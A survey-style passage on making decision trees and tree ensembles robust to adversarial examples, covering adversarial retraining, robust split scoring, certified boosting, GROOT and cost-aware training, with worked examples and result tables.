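Kantchelian and colleagues retrained boosted trees 60 times, and their results are the best evidence that a single round can be misleading. The first few rounds made the trees easier to fool, so anyone who stopped there would have concluded that retraining was harmful. The large improvement came only with more rounds.

Adversarial examples for a given ensemble also tend to change the same few features, which may explain the poor start. Cascioli and colleagues looked at 10,000 adversarial examples each for an MNIST model and a web-spam model. In both cases, fewer than 10% of the features were changed in more than 5% of the examples. Retraining on one such set makes the model rely less on those features, but it may then rely on others that are just as easy to attack. One-off augmentation leaves these new weaknesses in place, but attacking the retrained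 model can find them.

The two studies can't show how much of the difference comes from renewing the examples, because Kantchelian and colleagues also used far more of them. Their 60 rounds added 60 adversarial examples for every original digit, while Rajhans and Khawarey added one for every four training inputs. The studies also used different data, norms and attacks. Neither study ran a fair test, which would compare adding the same number of examples to the same model all at once with adding them over several rounds.

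A random forest has to be retrained in full each time the adversarial examples are renewed. Adversarial boosting doesn't work here because each tree is trained separately, not to correct the errors of earlier trees. But more rounds need not take much computation. For UNSW-NB15, one round of examples takes about 2.5 million queries to the model, given the size of the training set and 150 queries per example.

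More rounds would not fix the losses in other norms, since the boosted trees were still weaker in L1, L2 and L-infinity after 1,000 rounds of L0 examples. Rajhans and Khawarey trained and tested only within an L-infinity budget, so we can't tell from their results whether their models had similar losses. One alternative is to train on several attacks at once. Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024) do this for security classifiers in *CARE*. They weight the attacks in training to maximise the share of inputs that withstand all of them, and report that this works better than weighting the attacks equally or always training on the strongest one. Kantchelian and colleagues left open whether boosted trees can become more robust in all four norms at once.

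## Building robustness into the way trees are grown

Robust splitting changes how the tree-growing algorithm chooses each split, whereas one-off augmentation and adversarial boosting change the data that a tree learns from. The algorithm favours splits that still work after an attacker has moved the training points. It needs no adversarial examples, so it doesn't matter that a regrown tree may split in new places and make old examples irrelevant. Chen, Zhang, Boning and Hsieh proposed the method in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, with one version for single trees and one for XGBoost.

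### Scoring a split after the attack

Ordinary algorithms often score splits by information gain, the amount by which a split reduces entropy. Entropy measures how mixed the labels are. It is 1 for an even mix of two labels and 0 when all labels are the same. Chen and colleagues replace the score S with a robust score:

> RS(split) = minimum of S(split) over all ways of moving each training point by at most ε in every feature

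The algorithm then picks the split with the highest robust score.

An example with ten points in two dimensions shows why the best ordinary split may not be robust. An attacker can move each point by up to ε. The best ordinary split is a horizontal line, with an accuracy of 0.8. But all ten points are within ε of the line, so the attacker can push any of them across it, and the accuracy under attack is 0. A vertical line keeps an accuracy of 0.7 under any allowed attack.

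To see how the scores lead to the vertical line, suppose there are five points of each label and none can cross that line:

| Split | One side | Other side | Accuracy | Gain | Accuracy under attack | Gain under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 4 A, 1 B | 1 A, 4 B | 0.8 | 0.278 | 0 | 0 |
| Vertical | 4 A, 2 B | 1 A, 3 B | 0.7 | 0.125 | 0.7 | 0.125 |

The gain of the horizontal split falls to zero because the attacker can push all ten points to the same side. An ordinary tree would choose the horizontal split, and a robust tree would choose the vertical one.

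### Finding the worst case quickly

Only points within ε of the threshold can cross it, and Chen and colleagues call these the ambiguity set. Each can end up on either side, so m points allow 2^m arrangements, or about 10^30 for 100 points. Finding the worst arrangement is NP-hard in general, and the algorithm would have to find it for every threshold of every feature at every node.

Information gain with two labels, A and B, is an easier case because it depends only on how many points of each label fall on each side. Chen and colleagues prove that the gain falls as the share of A points that fall on the left gets closer to the share of B points that do. Their algorithm therefore looks for the arrangement that brings the two shares closest together.

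For example, suppose a node has ten points of each label, A and B. A split puts 8 A and 1 B on the left and the rest on the right, for an information gain of 0.397. Two of the A points on the left and three of the B points on the right are close enough to the threshold for an attack to move them across it. If all five cross, the left side has 6 A and 4 B, the right side has 4 A and 6 B, and the gain is only 0.029.

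XGBoost's score depends on derivatives of the loss at each point, so counting labels isn't enough. For speed, Chen and colleagues check only four arrangements and keep the lowest score. In the example above, with information gain as the score, they give:

| Arrangement of the ambiguity set | Gain |
|---|---|
| Nothing moves | 0.397 |
| All five points go right | 0.214 |
| All five points go left | 0.125 |
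| Every point changes sides | 0.029 |

Here the fourth arrangement is the worst case, but often none of the four is. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* instead uses a greedy search that takes the ambiguous points one by one and puts each on the side that makes the split worse. On four datasets, the search found a stronger attack than the four arrangements for 88% to 99.7% of the splits it scored.

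### Distances before and after

Chen and colleagues tested their models with the exact solver of Kantchelian and colleagues. These are the average L-infinity distances to the nearest adversarial example, with all features scaled to between 0 and 1:

| Model | Data | ε in training | Unaltered accuracy | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | Breast cancer | 0.3 | 94.2% → 94.8% | 0.173 → 0.463 |
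| | Diabetes | 0.2 | 74.7% → 68.8% | 0.060 → 0.203 |
| | Ionosphere (radar signals) | 0.2 | 92.9% → 98.6% | 0.096 → 0.358 |
| Boosted trees | Breast cancer | 0.3 | 96.4% → 97.8% | 0.201 → 0.406 |
| | Diabetes | 0.2 | 77.3% → 78.6% | 0.047 → 0.114 |
| | cod-rna (genetic sequences) | 0.2 | 96.5% → 88.0% | 0.034 → 0.054 |
| | ijcnn1 (engine misfires) | 0.1 | 98.0% → 95.9% | 0.031 → 0.037 |
| | MNIST 2s and 6s | 0.3 | 99.8% → 99.7% | 0.064 → 0.315 |
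| Random forest | Breast cancer | 0.3 | 99.3% → 99.3% | 0.244 → 0.396 |
| | Diabetes | 0.2 | 76.0% → 75.3% | 0.072 → 0.154 |
| | MNIST 2s and 6s | 0.3 | 98.3% → 98.6% | 0.121 → 0.341 |

The distance grew in every case, often with little or no loss of accuracy and sometimes with a gain. Chen and colleagues suggest that robust splitting discourages thresholds where data points are crowded together, which also protects against random noise in the training data.

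Accuracy fell most on cod-rna, where the training budget of 0.2 was probably far too large. The greedy method later used a budget of 0.035 on the same data and achieved both a larger distance (0.066) and a higher accuracy (89.6%). Like the defence score of Yang and colleagues, the averages leave out inputs that the model already gets wrong, so they can make a less accurate model look better than it is.

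Chen and colleagues used an attack that only queries the predicted labels when the models were too large for the exact solver or had more than two classes. On all ten MNIST digits, the distance rose from 0.072 to 0.373 and accuracy stayed at 98.0%. On HIGGS, a physics dataset with 10.5 million training examples, the distance rose only from 0.014 to 0.022 and accuracy fell from 76.0% to 70.9%. These distances are upper bounds and may be much too high. For the ordinary boosted model on 2s and 6s, the attack gave 0.168, while the exact distance was 0.064.

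The boosted models also became more robust in the L1 and L2 norms on all five datasets tested. On MNIST 2s and 6s, the average L1 distance rose from 0.72 to 1.84 and the L2 distance from 0.18 to 0.78. Adversarial boosting on L0 examples, by contrast, had made a model for the same digits less robust in both norms.

### A min-max problem for each split

Robust splitting has the same min-max structure as PGD training, but it attacks one candidate split at a time, along one feature, and never the finished tree or ensemble. The chosen split then stays fixed, whereas PGD training attacks the whole current network and can revise any of its parameters in later updates.

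A series of robust splits can add up to a less robust model. In a single tree, Chen and colleagues grow each branch from the points that originally belong there, ignoring points an attacker could push in from the other side. In boosting, each new tree corrects the errors that earlier trees make on unaltered inputs, which may differ from their errors under attack.

Results for different numbers of trees suggest that adding robust trees can make a forest easier to attack on some datasets. On covtype, where the task is to identify the type of forest from map data, going from 20 to 200 robust trees raised accuracy from 77.5% to 89.4% but cut the distance found by the query attack from 0.125 to 0.073. On MNIST, the distance grew slightly with more trees.

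Choosing splits greedily also does not guarantee the best tree. In *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Vos and Verwer used exact solvers to optimize the whole tree for robustness, and found that greedy methods had already come close to the optimal scores. For single trees, greedy splitting may therefore lose little in practice.

### Certified training of boosted trees

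Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, took the whole ensemble into account. They began with stumps, which are trees with a single split. The worst-case attack on an ensemble of stumps is easy to compute exactly, because each stump tests only one feature and an L-infinity budget lets the attacker change each feature independently.

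Suppose the input is (0.40, 0.70), the budget is 0.1, and a positive total means the correct label:

| Test | Value below the threshold | Value at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ against 0.45 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| x₁ against 0.35 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| x₂ against 0.50 | −0.7 | +0.8 |

The total for the original input is 2.4. The attacker can move x₁ anywhere from 0.30 to 0.50, and across that range the first two stumps together give at least 0.1. The third stump always gives 0.8, because x₂ can't fall below 0.60. The lowest total is therefore 0.9, which is positive, so no attack within the budget succeeds.

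Deeper trees test several features each, so the problem no longer separates in this way. For these trees, Andriushchenko and Hein add up the worst leaf value that the attacker can reach in each tree. If the sum is positive, the input is provably robust. The sum can be too pessimistic, because a single input may not reach the worst leaf in every tree. For the three stumps above, the sum is −0.5 − 0.4 + 0.8 = −0.1, which does not prove that the input is robust. However, no input can produce both of the first two values, because −0.5 requires x₁ to be at least 0.45 and −0.4 requires it to be below 0.35.

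Each new tree minimises a loss based on this worst-case sum. The loss is exponential, so an input's weight is e raised to the power of minus its sum. If the sum is 2 on the original input but −1 in the worst case, the weight rises from 0.14 to 2.7, and the input influences the next tree far more than in ordinary boosting, which would count it as already well classified. The method also takes the attack into account when choosing leaf values, and prunes each tree so that adding it always lowers the bound on the training loss.

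Andriushchenko and Hein compared this with robust splitting and with a form of in-loop adversarial training, which trained each new tree on equal numbers of original and adversarial examples. A short random search made those examples within an L-infinity budget. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered inputs and then exact robust accuracy, in per cent:

| Data | Budget | Ordinary | In-loop training | Robust splitting | Certified training |
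|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 99.3 / 19.0 | 100 / 73.0 | 99.3 / 86.9 | 99.3 / 93.4 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 77.3 / 44.8 | 73.4 / 53.2 | 77.9 / 59.7 | 72.7 / 64.3 |
| cod-rna | 0.025 | 96.6 / 62.4 | 89.1 / 75.2 | 89.8 / 75.8 | 93.1 / 78.7 |
| MNIST, 1s and 5s | 0.3 | 99.9 / 9.3 | 98.7 / 91.0 | 99.7 / 97.1 | 99.8 / 98.7 |
| MNIST, 2s and 6s | 0.3 | 99.6 / 10.4 | 97.7 / 84.9 | 99.5 / 93.1 | 99.3 / 96.2 |
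| Fashion-MNIST, sandals and sneakers | 0.1 | 98.3 / 0.2 | 94.5 / 85.9 | 96.9 / 86.8 | 96.4 / 92.0 |
| Traffic signs, speed 100 and roadworks | 8/255 | 99.1 / 94.0 | 99.0 / 91.6 | 98.5 / 90.3 | 97.4 / 95.3 |
| Traffic signs, speed 30 and 70 | 8/255 | 85.8 / 68.6 | 83.8 / 73.3 | 88.5 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 79.1 |

Certified training had the highest robust accuracy on all eight datasets, and robust splitting beat in-loop training on six. Because these are robust accuracies, they are better evidence than the average distances. For the certified models, the faster bound understated the exact robust accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

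The in-loop results also help explain why adversarial boosting made trees weaker in most norms. For L-infinity robustness, the bigger problem was probably training on L0 examples. Chen and colleagues blamed the first few trees, which see few adversarial examples and remain in the ensemble, but in-loop training adds trees in the same way and raised robust accuracy on 2s and 6s from 10.4% to 84.9%.

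The certified model for 2s and 6s almost always sets its split thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, where the allowed perturbations cannot push a black or white pixel across them. Such pixels make up over 80% of MNIST. The ordinary and in-loop models both have many thresholds close to 0 or 1.

On all ten MNIST digits, the certified trees had a robust accuracy of 87.5% at a budget of 0.3. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 89.3% under its strongest PGD test at that budget, but only the trees' figure is guaranteed. The method did much worse on CIFAR-10 photographs, with 41.5% accuracy on unaltered images and a guaranteed 25.3% under attack.

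### Faster scoring with GROOT

Certified training is slow because its running time grows with the square of the number of training points. Vos and Verwer (2020) developed GROOT, a faster form of robust splitting, in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*. GROOT uses Gini impurity, the chance that two points drawn at random from a node have different labels. The worst case for a split is again an equal share of each label on the left, and GROOT finds it with a formula instead of a search.

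In the simplest version, only malicious points move. Suppose six of ten benign points are on the left. Of ten malicious points, one is certainly on the left, two are certainly on the right, and the attacker can put the other seven on either side. The attacker's best choice is to put five of the seven on the left. Six of the ten points with each label are then on the left, so the split gives no information about the label. If the formula gives a number larger than the number of points that can move, the algorithm uses all of them.

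GROOT also tries more thresholds, including those exactly ε from a training point. It passes the moved points on to the branches they reach, so later splits partly account for attacks on earlier ones. Users can set a separate limit for each feature and choose what fraction of attackers to expect.

Vos and Verwer tested single trees of depth four on 14 datasets with an L-infinity budget of 0.1, and computed accuracy under attack exactly. Average accuracy under attack was 55.9% for ordinary trees, 74.9% for the four-arrangement method, and 76.9% for GROOT. TREANT, which optimises the loss under attack directly, scored 76.6%. On a spam dataset, GROOT raised accuracy under attack from 34.0% to 87.4%.

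GROOT improves only slightly on the four-arrangement method and takes about the same time, but it is much faster than the more exact methods. In a 2021 summary of the work, Vos and Verwer report that it trains single trees 1,000 to 1,000,000 times faster than TREANT, and forests 100 to 1,000 times faster than certified boosting.

Other researchers have changed what the algorithm optimises or how it searches. *Cultivating Archipelago of Forests* (2024) describes FPRDT, which chooses splits to directly minimise the number of errors under attack. Another algorithm, CoEvoRDT, evolves a population of trees alongside a population of perturbations, which brings back the repeated contest between model and attacker that robust splitting had removed.

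### Attackers' costs

An L-infinity budget lets an attacker change every feature by up to the same amount in either direction, which rarely matches what a real attacker can do. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles* therefore sets separate limits on increases and decreases for each feature. It tests this on links posted on Twitter, some of them spam, each described by 25 features. One feature is the average number of domains per server hosting a spam campaign's final pages. Raising it is easy, but lowering it would require renting more servers from hosts that tolerate crime, so the paper allows no decrease.

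The best cost-aware model allowed changes of 0.12, 0.06, 0.03 or 0, depending on their cost. The average cost of the lowest-cost successful attack, found by the exact solver, rose from 0.010 for an ordinary model to 0.106, which is the 10.6-fold improvement that the paper emphasises. Accuracy on unaltered links fell from 99.4% to 96.5%, and the false positive rate rose from 0.89% to 4.09%. The ordinary model flagged about 630 of the 71,070 harmless test links as spam and the cost-aware model about 2,900, which may be too many for a working filter.

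The paper concludes that cost-aware training can be better than a uniform budget in both accuracy and robustness. This is true at a uniform budget of 0.03:

| Training | Unaltered accuracy | False positives | Cheapest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.89% | 0.010 |
| Uniform budget, 0.03 | 96.6% | 5.49% | 0.080 |
| Uniform budget, 0.05 | 94.5% | 7.27% | 0.133 |
| Uniform budget, 0.10 | 91.9% | 11.96% | 0.156 |
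| Cost-aware, limits from 0.03 to 0.09 | 97.8% | 2.65% | 0.104 |
| Cost-aware, limits from 0 to 0.12 | 96.5% | 4.09% | 0.106 |

The larger uniform budgets raised the attack cost more than any cost-aware model did, but they also greatly reduced accuracy. Cost-aware training gives a better trade-off between attack cost and accuracy. Some of that advantage may come from the greedy search, because the models with a uniform budget used the four arrangements instead.

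Separate limits still can't express relationships between features, so training may lose accuracy by guarding against combinations of values that can't occur.

### Forests, boosted trees and running time

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, compared these methods on six datasets, tuning every model for both ordinary and robust accuracy. To set the budget for each dataset, they looked for the smallest L-infinity change that would fool an ordinary forest on about 10% of the inputs it classified correctly. These are median results on three of the datasets, with accuracy on unaltered inputs, robust accuracy and training time in seconds:

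| Method | Ionosphere | Malware | Payment fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 92% / 83% / 0.15 | 58% / 41% / 0.62 | 77% / 10% / 0.32 |
| Forest, four arrangements | 94% / 88% / 0.28 | 60% / 57% / 4.06 | 76% / 73% / 2.20 |
| Forest, GROOT | 94% / 92% / 0.53 | 59% / 58% / 3.20 | 77% / 76% / 2.51 |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 85% / 80% / 0.19 | 56% / 45% / 1.86 | 76% / 3% / 2.20 |
| Boosted trees, four arrangements | 91% / 80% / 0.29 | 59% / 46% / 14.05 | 74% / 41% / 3.14 |
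| Certified boosting | 92% / 90% / 36.4 | 60% / 60% / 442 | 78% / 78% / 2,823 |

Robust forests did nearly as well as certified boosting in a small fraction of the time. They also lost almost no ordinary accuracy, though the budgets were small (0.04 for ionosphere, 0.007 for malware and 0.00015 for fraud). On the fraud data, the robust methods may have needed only to move thresholds very slightly away from the training points. The attack also fooled the ordinary forest on 87% of the fraud inputs it had classified correctly, far more than intended.

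The four-arrangement method beat ordinary boosting on five of the six datasets, although usually by only a few points. Gerlach and colleagues conclude, somewhat harshly, that it did not make boosted trees more robust, and say they don't know why. One likely reason for the small gains is that each new tree is grown without accounting for how an attack changes the earlier trees' outputs. Certified boosting does account for this, and it worked well.

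Robust splitting suits random forests better than boosted trees because the trees in a forest don't depend on one another. If most trees in a majority-vote forest keep the correct label under every allowed change to the input, the forest does too. Each boosted tree corrects the errors of the trees before it, so its own robustness is weaker evidence that the combined prediction is robust.

*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles* also found larger gains for forests than for boosted trees. With a uniform budget, the greedy search made the average distance 3.5 times as large as with ordinary training for forests, and 2.8 times as large for boosted trees. The paper reports that the average distance for forests was 1.7 times as large as with the four-arrangement method, but the four datasets in its table average about 1.5 times. The largest of those four gains was on ijcnn1, where 90.5% of inputs are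 in one class and the forest, with an accuracy of 92.3%, rarely predicted the other class.

Gerlach and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times as long to verify the two kinds of robust forest as to train them, and they had to verify every candidate during tuning. Boosted trees were faster to verify, which partly offsets the slow training of certified boosting.

Robust splitting has not displaced retraining, which Rajhans and Khawarev still chose for their tree ensembles in 2026.
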